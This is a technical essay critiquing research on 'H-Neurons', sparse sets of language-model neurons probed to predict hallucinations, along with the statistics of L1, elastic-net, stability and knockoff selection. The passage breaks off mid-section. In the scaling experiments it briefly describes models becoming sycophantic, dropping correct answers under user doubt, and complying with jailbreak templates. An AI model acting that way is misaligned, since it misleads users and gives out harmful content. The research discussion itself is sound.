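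$$\overline{\text{CETT}}_{j,\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\text{CETT}_{j,t}, \qquad \overline{\text{CETT}}_{j,\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|T \setminus A|}\sum_{t \in T \setminus A}\text{CETT}_{j,t}$$

If the answer is two tokens long and a neuron's CETTs on those tokens are 0.035 and 0.025, the neuron's answer average is 0.03. The second average measures how strongly the neuron contributes to the rest of the text.

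### The labels, and a contradiction in how the paper states them

Each reply yields two rows of training data, one with each neuron's average over the answer tokens and one with its average over the other tokens. Gao and colleagues explain that only the answer tokens of hallucinated replies are positive examples. Correct answers and all non-answer text are negative examples, to avoid selecting neurons that respond to any factual claim or are active throughout a reply.

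The label formula in the paper assigns the classes differently:

| Row of training data | Share of rows | Label in the written explanation | Label in the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, hallucinated reply | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| Answer tokens, correct reply | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| Other tokens, either kind of reply | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If the formula were right, neurons with positive weights would be more active on correct answers. An earlier sentence in the methods matches the formula, describing a search for neurons that are more active on faithful outputs than on hallucinated ones. But the rest of the paper matches the written explanation, including the definition of the probe's output as the probability of a hallucination, so the formula is probably a mistake. The mistake matters for replication because the two versions train different classifiers and would select different neurons.

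Even if the labels follow the explanation in words, the scheme can select some of the neurons it is meant to exclude. A neuron that is active on every answer token, true or false, and silent elsewhere would be positively correlated with the label, because half of the rows on which it is active are positive and none of the others are. A probe with no useful information would give every row a probability of 0.25, for an average log loss of 0.56. If this neuron marked answer tokens perfectly, the probe could give answer rows 0.5 and all other rows almost zero. This would lower the loss by 38%, to 0.35, even though the probe still couldn't tell a hallucination from a correct answer.

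A neuron of this kind could receive a positive weight and count as an H-Neuron without hurting the probe's test results. Gao and colleagues test the probe only on answer tokens, where the neuron would add roughly the same amount to every score. Training on the answer rows alone would remove this reason for the positive weight, because half of those rows are positive and the neuron would then have no correlation with the label.

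### How the penalty decides the number of neurons

The classifier is an L1-penalised logistic regression. Only neurons with positive weights count as H-Neurons. Neurons with negative weights are relatively more active in the negative examples.

Gao and colleagues chose an L1 penalty because they expected a sparse subset of neurons to drive hallucinations. A sparse result is weak evidence for that expectation, because a large enough L1 penalty leaves few neurons in the probe whatever the model is like. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of neurons and measured how performance changed, which gives better evidence of how widely the information is spread.

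The scale of the features also affects which neurons the probe selects. A neuron whose CETT varies by about 0.001 between replies needs a weight of 1,000 to change the log-odds by one, while a neuron that varies by 0.01 needs only 100. The L1 penalty is therefore ten times as large for the first neuron. Unless researchers first rescale the features to a common spread, the method favours neurons with large contributions over equally informative neurons with smaller ones.

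Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by grid search. For each candidate value, they added the probe's accuracy on held-out data to the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed, then took the value with the highest sum. Suppose one penalty selects 100 neurons, with a probe accuracy of 78% and a TriviaQA score of 48%, while a stronger one selects 35, with 76% and 52%. The sums are 126 and 128, so they would choose the stronger penalty even though its probe is less accurate.

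The rule is useful because a weak penalty might select neurons that the model needs for ordinary language, and suppressing those would damage the model. But it also means that the effects of suppression influence the choice of neurons before the intervention experiments begin. The rule favours sets whose suppression maintains or raises TriviaQA performance. A later finding that suppression leaves this performance intact would partly reflect the selection, so only data not used in the grid search could test it fairly.

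This circularity is less serious for the four benchmarks in the main intervention experiments because they measure something else, although one of them reuses TriviaQA questions.

### Detection compared with random neurons

To test the probe, Gao and colleagues took one sampled reply per question and kept equal numbers of correct and hallucinated replies. They used questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (open-domain questions from the web) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). The probe received only the answer averages. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

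For Gemma 3 4B, the selected neurons make up 0.10‰ (per thousand) of the total. With 348,160 neurons in the model, that is about 35. The paper's headline figure of less than 0.1% would allow ten times as many. These are the accuracies for that model:

| Test questions | H-Neurons | Random neurons | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 62.0% | 14.9 |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 59.7% | 11.0 |
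| BioASQ | 71.0% | 56.0% | 15.0 |

The selected neurons clearly do better on two datasets that the probe never saw in training. This is good evidence for the study's most modest claim, that a few dozen neurons can help detect wrong answers to short factual questions.

The random neurons are also informative. Guessing would score 50%. On TriviaQA, the H-Neurons beat that by 26.9 points and about 35 random neurons beat it by 12.0, which is 45% of the H-Neurons' gain. The share is 47% on NQ-Open and 29% on BioASQ. Information related to hallucination must therefore be present well outside the selected set. The H-Neurons are a better sample of that information than a random draw, but this is a more modest finding than locating where the model stores it.

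Gao and colleagues calculate these differences by subtracting the accuracy of random neurons. Cavus and colleagues quote them as +0.149, +0.110 and +0.150 and state that their own AUROC gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ are larger, but they calculate those gaps by subtracting an AUROC of 0.5. Measured against guessing, the original TriviaQA result would be a gap of 26.9 points in accuracy, which is still not on the same scale as AUROC. Cavus and colleagues also attribute the original figures to a different model family, although the figures match the results for Gemma 3 4B, one of the two models in their own experiments.

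The H-Neuron probe does not always outperform a probe on random neurons. Gao and colleagues also tested questions that have no true answer because they concern invented entities. With Llama 3.1 8B, the H-Neuron probe was 43.1% accurate on these questions, below both the 50.6% for random neurons and the 50% expected from guessing.

One possible reason is that the scores have shifted, so that the probe still ranks the replies usefully but puts nearly all of them on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off. Another is that the neurons track something that differs between the two settings, such as whether the model recalls anything about the subject. In TriviaQA, a model that answers correctly usually does. With an invented entity, it has nothing to recall, whether it makes up an answer or admits that it does not know. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

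Gao and colleagues describe the neurons as generalising across datasets. They tested this by selecting one set of neurons on TriviaQA and applying the same classifier to the other questions. They did not repeat the selection on BioASQ to see whether it returned the same neurons, and Cavus and colleagues point out that the original paper does not report how much neuron sets overlap. If many neurons carry similar information, a set chosen on trivia could work well on biomedical questions even if a new search on those questions returned almost entirely different neurons.

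### Turning the neurons up and down

To test whether H-Neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues used activation scaling, with the factor α ranging from 0 (complete suppression) to 3 (triple strength). They show that a neuron's CETT grows almost in proportion to α. The scaled contribution is α times its old length, while the block's whole output becomes h_t + (α − 1)h_t^(j), so

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t}(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert h_t^{(j)}\rVert_2}{\lVert h_t + (\alpha-1)h_t^{(j)}\rVert_2} \approx \alpha\,\text{CETT}_{j,t}$$

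The approximation works because one neuron contributes very little of the block's output. If a neuron's CETT is normally 0.02, tripling its activation gives 0.06 by the approximation and between 0.058 and 0.063 by the exact formula, depending on whether the neuron's contribution points the same way as the rest of the output.

This shows that α smoothly controls the neuron's direct contribution, but the model's behaviour need not change in proportion. Later layers process the altered vector non-linearly, and changing an early H-Neuron also changes the input to every H-Neuron in the layers above.

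Gao and colleagues had a particular hypothesis about what would change. A model that makes up an answer is, in one sense, being too obliging: the user asked for a fact, and the model supplies something that looks like one instead of admitting ignorance. They call this over-compliance, meaning a tendency to satisfy a prompt at the expense of truth, safety or integrity. If H-Neurons drive this tendency, scaling them should also affect other situations in which a model ought to resist the user. They tested four:

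| Benchmark | What the model receives | What counts as compliance | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise | Answering without correcting the premise | GPT-4o |
| FaithEval, counterfactual part | A made-up passage and a question about it | Giving the answer that fits the passage | Automatic rules |
| Sycophancy | A user's doubt about the model's first answer | Changing a correct answer to a wrong one | Automatic rules, with GPT-4o where they fail |
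| Jailbreak | A harmful request in a template meant to defeat safety training | Giving harmful information | GPT-4o |

The sycophancy test combines questions from five datasets, including TriviaQA and mathematics problems. The jailbreak test has 390 cases, 30 from each of 13 kinds of forbidden request.

On average, compliance rose as the researchers increased α, with a slope of about 3.03 for the smaller models and 2.40 for the larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points of compliance per unit of α, going from complete suppression (α = 0) to triple strength (α = 3) adds about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

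The effects are modest, and a single benchmark would not measure them very precisely. With 390 cases, a compliance rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Averages over several models and benchmarks are more precise. The difference between small and large models is harder to interpret because each model has its own set of H-Neurons. The smaller models may be more sensitive, or the intervention may have changed a larger part of their output.

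### Does over-compliance explain hallucination?

None of the four benchmarks measures how often a model answers ordinary factual questions correctly. The experiments link compliance with questionable prompts to neurons that were chosen because they predict wrong trivia answers. The further claim that compliance causes those wrong answers is an interpretation.

The benchmarks also differ in how well they fit the idea. The FaithEval prompt includes an instruction to answer from the supplied passage, so a model that does so is following instructions, even though the passage is false. The sycophancy measure counts only changes from right to wrong. If scaling made a model change its answers more often in both directions, the score would rise even though the model had become less consistent, not more sycophantic.

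In both FalseQA and the jailbreak test, complying also largely means giving the requested answer, and resisting means objecting or refusing. Neurons that are active whenever a model states an answer could affect this choice without being connected to falsehood, and the training labels do not rule out such neurons. This explanation fits the other two benchmarks less well, because the model gives an answer either way. Gao and colleagues could test it by scaling neurons that distinguish answer tokens from other tokens but do not distinguish true answers from false ones.

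A more basic alternative explanation is that the scaling damages the model generally. Instruction tuning trains a model to correct false premises and refuse harmful requests, and tripling the activations of any arbitrary group of neurons might weaken these behaviors. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection, but the first version of their paper describes no such control for the scaling experiments.

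*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which looks for neurons behind invented references, ran this control by suppressing the same number of random neurons in five separate trials. It also checked that the model still produced output in the required format, since a drop in errors would mean little if the model had stopped writing usable references. The output met the format in at least 97% of cases under every condition.

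The choice of random neurons matters as well. Zhang and colleagues found that most neurons in LLaMA-2 7B have very small outputs, a few have large ones, and the average output grows in later layers. A random draw will therefore consist mostly of neurons whose removal makes little difference. If H-Neurons tend to have large outputs, they could affect behaviour more than the random set for that reason alone. A stricter control would draw neurons from the same layers with similar CETT values. Cavus and colleagues match the layers in their replication and find only small effects on accuracy.

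*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tests the missing outcome most directly. The study scaled H-Neurons, selected separately for each subject domain, in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and measured the hallucination rate on 200 held-out questions per domain. With the neurons set to zero, the rate was 0.0019 higher, or about a fifth of a percentage point (p = 0.316). Scaling random neurons had almost no effect at any strength.

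This result is consistent with the compliance experiments, because the two studies measure different behaviour and use different sets of neurons. The neurons could make a model more willing to accept a false premise without determining whether it knows the capital of a country. But that possibility weakens the proposed explanation of hallucination. If factual errors came mainly from over-compliance, and these neurons controlled over-compliance, suppressing them should have reduced the errors.

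Gao and colleagues caution that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination effectively, and that any method would also have to preserve the model's helpfulness.

### Do the neurons come from pre-training?

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning and related methods then teach it to answer questions and follow requests. Gao and colleagues wanted to know at which stage H-Neurons appear. Developers might avoid creating them by changing how they tune a model if the neurons come from the second stage, but may have to intervene earlier if they come from pre-training.

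In the first of two tests, the researchers applied the probes they had trained on the instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models, without retraining. A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so they added an "Answer:" cue to each question and stopped the model at the end of the line. They scored the probes by AUROC, which needs no fixed cut-off, because overall activation levels can differ between the base and instruction-tuned models.

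The AUROC was above 0.5 for all six models on all three datasets, and the Mistral models scored above 0.86 on TriviaQA. For Mistral, this is good evidence that much of the predictive signal exists before instruction tuning. The results also rule out instruction tuning as the only source of the neurons' link with errors.

The comparison with 0.5 is lenient, however. Random neurons had already reached 62% accuracy in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, so a probe on random neurons might also beat 0.5 in a base model. To show that the H-Neurons in particular date from pre-training, researchers would need to transfer random-neuron probes in the same way and report the difference.

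The second test looks at how much instruction tuning changed each neuron's weights. For a neuron's row in the up-projection and its column in the down-projection, Gao and colleagues compute

$$\Delta_j = 1 - \cos\big(W^{(j,\text{base})},\, W^{(j,\text{chat})}\big)$$

The result is 0 if the weights still point in the same direction after tuning and 1 if the new direction is at right angles to the old one. The researchers put the two values on a common scale, average them and rank all neurons in the model. A rank near 0 means a neuron changed more than almost all others, and a rank near 1 means it changed less than almost all others. A random group of neurons would have an average rank of about 0.5.

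The H-Neurons of Mistral-Small had an average rank of about 0.97, so tuning had changed them much less than most of the model's other neurons. In the Gemma and Llama models the averages were above 0.58, which the researchers report as statistically significant. An average close to 0.58 would still be only a mild tendency to change less, and many H-Neurons could have changed more than the typical neuron.

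The measure also leaves out each neuron's gate weights. Tuning could change when a neuron activates by changing those weights, and the neuron would still appear stable. Cosine distance also ignores changes in the length of the weight vectors, although a longer down-projection column would make the neuron more influential.

A neuron may change little during tuning for a reason unrelated to hallucination. Tuning alters a neuron mainly when it affects the model's errors on the tuning examples. If those examples rarely involve obscure facts, any neuron active mostly on obscure facts would change little.

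Gao and colleagues connect their results to a theoretical argument about pre-training. Next-token prediction rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true, so a model learns to produce a plausible name or date even when it doesn't know the right one. The argument is reasonable, but neither test examines how this learning happens. Both tests compare the end of pre-training with the end of tuning, and they don't show when during pre-training the neurons become predictive or whether the neurons cause errors in the base model. Repeating the probes and the scaling experiments on checkpoints saved during pre-training would address both questions.

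## Why an L1 probe picks one neuron from a correlated group

Gao and colleagues chose their H-Neurons with an L1 penalty, and Cavus and colleagues did the same in their replication. If several neurons carry nearly the same information about an answer, a strong L1 penalty tends to keep one of them and set the others' weights to zero. Small details of the training data can then determine which neuron it keeps. Statisticians have studied this problem and proposed several remedies in genetics, where researchers look for a few relevant genes among thousands with only about a hundred samples.

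### Two neurons with the same information

Suppose that two neurons have the same value x on every answer, and that a probe fits the labels best when their weights add up to 2. Together they contribute w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x to the probe's total, so every way of splitting the weight gives the same predictions. Only the penalty differs:

| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
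| (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | 4 | 10 |

The L1 penalty is 2 for every split of the weight between the two neurons without a negative weight, so the fitting algorithm determines which split the researcher gets. An algorithm that starts from zero and adjusts one weight at a time would give the whole weight to whichever neuron it reaches first, because the other then has nothing to add. The L2 penalty is lowest for the equal split, so an L2 probe keeps both neurons.

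*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves that regression gives identical features equal weights if the penalty is strictly convex, as the L2 penalty is. The proof replaces two unequal weights with their average. This leaves the predictions unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the unequal weights cannot have been the best solution. The L1 penalty is convex but not strictly convex, and averaging the weights can leave the penalty unchanged.

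### Near-copies

Neurons in a real model are rarely exact copies, but near-copies can produce the same result. The arithmetic is easiest for the lasso, which adds an L1 penalty to ordinary least-squares regression, and for ridge regression, which adds an L2 penalty. With all features on a common scale, they minimise

$$\text{lasso:}\ \ \tfrac12\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j|w_j| \qquad\qquad \text{ridge:}\ \ \tfrac12\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

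where y is the list of labels and Xw the list of predictions. Suppose that two neurons have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.61 and 0.60 with the label. With λ = 0.1, the lasso gives them weights of 0.51 and 0. The second neuron stays at zero for every λ above about 0.002. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives them 0.21 and 0.20.

In a sample of 100 answers, a gap of 0.01 between the two correlations is well within sampling error. Another 100 answers could easily reverse it. The lasso would then give all the weight to the other neuron, while the ridge weights would hardly change.

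The lasso can keep both neurons in the pair. If the second neuron's correlation with the label were 0.606, the lasso would keep it along with the first once λ fell below 0.21. A stronger penalty would exclude the second neuron, and a probe that reduces hundreds of thousands of neurons to a few dozen needs a strong penalty.

*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso and worked out the case of two features. If both least-squares weights are positive, the lasso subtracts the same amount from each until the smaller one reaches zero. For example, weights of 6 and 3 become 4 and 1, then 3 and 0, as the penalty increases. This happens whatever the correlation between the features. Ridge regression moves the weights of correlated features closer together, because equal weights have a smaller sum of squares for a given total.

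Zou and Hastie compared the lasso, which uses an L1 penalty, with the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties. They generated 100 observations of six features and an outcome that depended strongly on one hidden quantity and weakly on another. Three features were noisy copies of the first quantity, one with its sign reversed, and the other three were noisy copies of the second. As the penalty varied, the lasso's weights changed erratically and did not reveal the two groups. The elastic net's weights changed smoothly, and the members of each group stayed together.

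Correlation can also lead the lasso to select an irrelevant feature. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) gives the condition under which the lasso selects exactly the relevant features as the sample grows. The condition is that no irrelevant feature too closely resembles the combined effect of the relevant ones. This is measured by predicting each irrelevant feature from the relevant ones by least squares, then adding up the coefficients, with the sign reversed for any coefficient whose feature has a negative true weight. The sum must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature.

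In their example, two independent features determine the outcome. A third feature has a correlation of ρ with each of them but adds no information once they are known. Regressing the third feature on the other two gives two coefficients of ρ, so the condition fails once ρ exceeds 0.5. In simulations with 200 observations and 200 features, the lasso always included the third feature when the condition failed. This can happen even when no two features are nearly identical. A researcher with a hallucination probe cannot check the condition directly, because that requires knowing which neurons are relevant.

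### How much two fits agree

The effect on stability is easy to estimate in a simplified case. Suppose that a probe needs k separate signals, that m interchangeable neurons carry each signal, and that every fit selects one neuron per signal at random. Two fits then choose the same neuron for a given signal with probability 1/m. They share about k/m neurons and contain 2k − k/m different neurons between them, so

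$$J \approx \frac{k/m}{2k - k/m} = \frac{1}{2m-1}$$

For a probe with ten signals, this gives:

| Interchangeable neurons per signal (m) | Neurons shared by two fits, out of 10 | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.11 |

With only two neurons for each of the ten signals, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different selections would detect hallucinations about equally well. A researcher who fitted the probe once would see a good AUROC and one list of ten neurons, with no indication that the other 1,023 lists would have worked about as well.

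The assumption of random choice has some theoretical support. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that when researchers can observe a hidden quantity only through noisy stand-ins, the lasso tends to select either of two equally good stand-ins with equal probability.

In practice, one neuron may be slightly better than its substitutes. If the probe selects the better neuron in 90% of fits and its only substitute in the other 10%, two fits choose the same neuron with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.69. Cavus and colleagues measured similarities of 0.45 to 0.69 on resampled data, so this value is at the top of their range. Even a fairly stable list could therefore consist of neurons that each have a nearly equal substitute.

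### A lasso probe over attention heads

The same pattern may occur outside feed-forward neurons. A transformer has many attention heads, and each distributes its own weights over the tokens so far. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) trained an L1 probe on one number per head and examined which heads the probe selected.

The number measures how concentrated a head's attention is. If the head can attend to T tokens, and H(P) is the entropy of its attention weights P, the number is

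$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,\text{uniform}) = \log T - H(P)$$

The value is zero when the head spreads its attention evenly. With eight tokens, it reaches log 8, about 2.08, when all the attention goes to one token. Van Dijk averaged the values over the tokens of each answer and used logistic regression with C = 1.0 to predict whether the answer was correct. The labels came from string matching for trivia and multi-step questions, from the chosen letter for multiple-choice questions, and from the final number for mathematics.

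The study covered three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was between 0.835 and 0.846, with a standard deviation of at most 0.004 over repeated samples and cross-validation splits.

The selected heads were less stable. Van Dijk repeated the selection over random shuffles of the data and counted how often each head appeared. The results table gives counts out of ten, although the set-up describes only three random seeds. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, one listed head appeared in nine shuffles and another in six. The two heads listed for Qwen3 4B each appeared in six. For Mistral 7B, one head appeared in all ten shuffles and two others in six.

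Shuffling probably makes the selection look more stable than it would be on new questions, because the training sets overlap. Two random 80% samples of the same questions share, on average, 80% of their members. A head that drops out in four of ten such fits could drop out more often if each fit used new questions.

The selected heads also varied between datasets. No head appeared for all four, and the most widely shared, a Mistral head, appeared for three. Van Dijk also found no head at the same layer and position in all three models. That comparison is not very informative, because the models were trained separately and there is no reason to expect heads at the same position to have the same function.

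van Dijk also removed the heads with the largest weights from the probe's inputs, for Llama on TriviaQA:

| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.858 |
| Top 5 | 0.857 |
| Top 10 | 0.853 |
| Top 20 | 0.862 |
| Top 50 | 0.872 |

This is good evidence that the probe's chosen heads are not the only ones that work, since it could replace 50 of the most important ones without loss. Van Dijk attributes the result to correlation between heads. The small rise at the end is not evidence of an improvement. The study's main results give 0.835 for the same model and dataset with no heads removed, so differences of one or two hundredths are no larger than those between its own experiments.

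The detection result should be compared with a stronger baseline than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. In the study's checks, the length of the generated answer has an AUROC of 0.36, which van Dijk describes as close to chance or weakly reversed. Scoring shorter answers higher gives 0.64. The main result for Llama on TriviaQA beats that simple rule by about 0.20, whereas it beats chance by 0.335.

### Penalty strength, scale and chance

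Correlation between neurons mainly affects which ones a probe selects and has little effect on the probe's AUROC. Three features of the fitting procedure can also affect the selection, and some of them can inflate a reported gap.

The strength of the penalty determines how many neurons keep nonzero weights. The selection can vary even with few features. In Tibshirani's analysis of prostate cancer data, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measurements. Zou and Hastie trained on 67 of the patients, chose the penalty by tenfold cross-validation, and kept five. When Tibshirani refitted the lasso on 200 resampled versions of the data, only two of his three selected measurements had weights whose central 90% range excluded zero.

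A probe's lead over an equal number of random neurons depends on how many neurons survive the L1 penalty, because a larger random set contains more information. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, L1 selection beat random selection by 0.245 in F1 with one neuron but by 0.151 with eight, even though the selected neurons' own score had risen. A stronger penalty can therefore make the result look sparser and increase its lead over random neurons. It does not increase the probe's lead over a fixed baseline of 0.5, and reduces that lead if the probe loses useful neurons. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting scores for both the selected and the random neurons over a range of neuron counts.

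The L1 penalty also favours neurons whose values vary more between answers. Tibshirani, Zou and Hastie, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann all put their features on a common scale to avoid this. Without that step, the selection can look more reliable than it is. If neuron A's values are always twice neuron B's, the probe selects A in every fit, so the selections have a Jaccard similarity of 1 even though B predicts equally well. An L2 probe would keep both neurons, with twice as much weight on A.

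Poor scaling mostly changes which neurons the probe selects, and may lower the AUROC if it keeps informative neurons out. But it can inflate the selected neurons' lead over random ones. Zhang and colleagues found that most neurons have small outputs, so a random set will contain many neurons that need large weights. If researchers train the random-neuron classifier on unscaled features with the same penalty, the penalty restricts that classifier more than the one trained on the selected neurons.

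The last problem is that there are far more neurons than examples. If none of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons were related to hallucination and their values were independent, about 120 would still have a correlation with the label stronger than 0.08 by chance in a set of 2,000 labelled answers. The strongest correlation would be about 0.1. Real neurons are correlated, so there are fewer independent chances of such a match, but still many.

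Meinshausen and Bühlmann demonstrated such chance selections with real data on 4,088 genes and vitamin production in 115 samples of a bacterium. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which removed any real connection between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the lasso still included 14 shuffled genes. Cross-validation measures prediction error, which a few irrelevant features with small weights increase only slightly.

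Neurons selected because of chance correlations do not inflate AUROC on questions that were not used to select them, and if they have any effect there, they usually lower it. They can inflate it considerably if researchers select neurons using all the data and only then set some aside for testing. By a rough calculation, the ten most strongly correlated of the imaginary unconnected neurons would together reach an AUROC of about 0.67 on such a test set, compared with 0.5 on new questions. Choosing the penalty by its test score would inflate AUROC in a similar way, though usually by less.

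### The elastic net

Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net to combine the L1 penalty's sparsity with the L2 penalty's equal treatment of similar features. For a hallucination probe with log loss L(w), it minimises

$$L(w) + \lambda_1\sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2\sum_j w_j^2$$

In the example of two identical neurons, with λ₁ and λ₂ both equal to 1, the elastic net penalty is 2 + 4 = 6 for weights (2, 0) and 2 + 2 = 4 for (1, 1). The elastic net therefore keeps both neurons, and its L1 term can still set the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero.

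For near-copies, Zou and Hastie prove a limit on how far the weights can differ. The result applies to least-squares regression with features on a common scale, for two weights of the same sign:

$$\frac{|\hat w_i - \hat w_j|}{\lVert y\rVert} \le \frac{1}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two features and ‖y‖ is the norm of the outcome vector. With λ₂ = 1 and a correlation of 0.995, the two weights can differ by at most a tenth of ‖y‖. The limit loosens as λ₂ falls and disappears at λ₂ = 0, where the penalty is the same as the lasso's.

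The original method shrank the weights twice, once through each penalty, which made its predictions less accurate. Zou and Hastie corrected for this by multiplying all the weights by 1 + λ₂. The correction doesn't change which features the method selects or a probe's AUROC.

One simulation compared the lasso with the elastic net on data with 40 features, of which 15 were relevant and 25 were noise. The relevant features formed three groups of five near-copies. With 50 training observations, the lasso selected a median of 11 features and the elastic net selected a median of 16. The elastic net also predicted better, with a median squared error of 34.5, compared with 46.6 for the lasso.

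The elastic net can also select more features than there are examples, which the lasso cannot do. In data from 38 leukaemia patients, the elastic net selected 45 of 7,129 genes, whereas the lasso could have selected at most 38. The elastic net then classified all 34 test patients correctly.

For hallucination probes, the elastic net would produce a longer list of neurons than an L1 probe, and the list would be less sensitive to small changes in the data. Its length would still depend on the researcher's choices, because the researcher sets two penalties instead of one. The list also doesn't show which neurons are substitutes for one another. Five near-identical neurons would each get a moderate weight, so a researcher who ranks neurons by weight could place all five below a single neuron whose signal is weaker but not shared.

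### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann take a different approach, which is to fit the probe many times and keep only the features that it selects repeatedly. Their procedure, called stability selection, works with any selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the examples.
2. Run the selection on that half, over a chosen range of penalties, and record every selected feature.
3. Repeat about 100 times with different halves.
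4. Calculate how often each feature was selected at each penalty, and keep its highest frequency.
5. Select the features whose frequency reaches a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

When there are more features than examples, this takes about 25 times as much computation as a single lasso fit and about three times as much as tenfold cross-validation.

In the experiment with shuffled genes, only three of the six real genes stood out from the shuffled ones under the ordinary lasso. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all real.

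The method also limits the expected number of false selections, E(V). If p is the number of features, q the average number selected in one half-sample over the whole range of penalties, and π the threshold,

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

For Gemma 3 4B, p is 348,160. If the probe selected an average of 35 neurons on each half-sample and the threshold were 0.6, the limit would be (1/0.2) × (1,225/348,160), or about 0.02 false selections. The limit is this low because p is so large that probes trained on two unrelated halves of the data would rarely select the same irrelevant neuron.

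The guarantee assumes that the selection method does no worse than random guessing, which is a mild assumption, and that all irrelevant features behave alike, so each is equally likely to be selected. Correlated neurons are likely to violate the second assumption, because an irrelevant neuron that resembles a relevant one is much more likely to be selected than the rest. In tests on two real sets of genetic features with simulated outcomes, false selections stayed close to or below the intended level, even though the second assumption probably did not hold. Those datasets had 660 and 4,088 features, so the tests offer limited reassurance about a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

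A later analysis, *Variable selection with error control* (2011), uses both halves of each random split. Its guarantee limits the number of selected features that had a low chance of selection in a single fit, rather than the number of selected features that are irrelevant. This suits hallucination probes, where even random neurons carry some information and the boundary between relevant and irrelevant neurons is unclear.

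Interchangeable neurons cause a more serious problem for stability selection, because each can miss the threshold even when the signal is strong. Suppose three neurons carry the same signal and the lasso selects one of them in every half-sample. Each neuron is then selected in about a third of the half-samples, for a frequency of about 0.33. With a threshold of 0.6, the procedure rejects all three, although every fit included one of them. Two such neurons would each have a frequency of about 0.5 and would also be rejected.

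*Cluster Stability Selection* calls this "vote splitting". It shows that when two features are good proxies for an important quantity, stability selection can rank both below a feature that has a weaker signal but no substitute, even though the proxies would predict better. An empty or very short list from stability selection is therefore poor evidence that a model's neurons carry no signal about hallucination.

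Meinshausen and Bühlmann also propose a randomised lasso, which increases the penalty on each feature by a random factor in every fit. In their example where an irrelevant third feature correlates with two relevant ones, the ordinary lasso always selects all three. The randomised version selects the two relevant features almost every time and the third much less often. For interchangeable neurons, though, the random penalties could make vote splitting worse, because a neuron slightly better than its substitutes would not be selected in fits where it received a larger penalty than they did.

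### Selecting clusters

Vote splitting disappears if researchers count how often at least one member of a group is selected. In the example of three interchangeable neurons, the group's selection frequency is 1, because every half-sample selects one of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's definitions already allow this.

To use this approach on a language model, researchers would first group neurons whose activations are strongly correlated. They could then apply stability selection to the groups, or replace each group with the average of its members and train the probe on the averages. Averaging may also improve detection. If three neurons each combine the same signal with independent noise of equal variance, averaging them keeps the signal and cuts the noise variance to a third.

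The data alone do not determine the groups. If neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.28. One grouping rule would put all three together, and another would separate A from C. Computing every correlation also takes considerable work because Gemma 3 4B has about 61 billion pairs of neurons, although researchers can do it in blocks. As with any other selection step, they should form the groups without using test questions.

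A result about a cluster can support the more modest claim that a group of neurons carries a signal, without implying that any one of them is special. If researchers suppress one neuron and leave its near-copies active, the model may lose only part of the signal, so a small effect would not show that the signal is unimportant. Suppressing the whole cluster would test the signal's importance more directly, although neurons with similar activations can still affect the model differently because each has its own column in the down-projection.

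Cavus and colleagues and van Dijk, in two recent probe studies, propose ways to account for correlated components but leave them for future work. Cavus and colleagues propose a control that samples neurons strongly correlated with the selected ones, and van Dijk suggests grouping attention heads by similar behaviour.

### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, address false selections by pairing every feature with an artificial one, called a knockoff. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but it is related to the outcome only through those correlations. A feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its knockoff.

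The method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features whose true weight is zero. At a rate of 10%, a researcher who selects 100 features can expect about 10 of them to have a true weight of zero.

The researcher first constructs a knockoff of each feature from the original features, without using the outcomes. If feature j has a correlation of ρ with another feature i, j's knockoff must also have a correlation of ρ with i. The knockoff's correlation with j itself is 1 − sⱼ, and the researcher makes sⱼ as large as possible so that the two differ.

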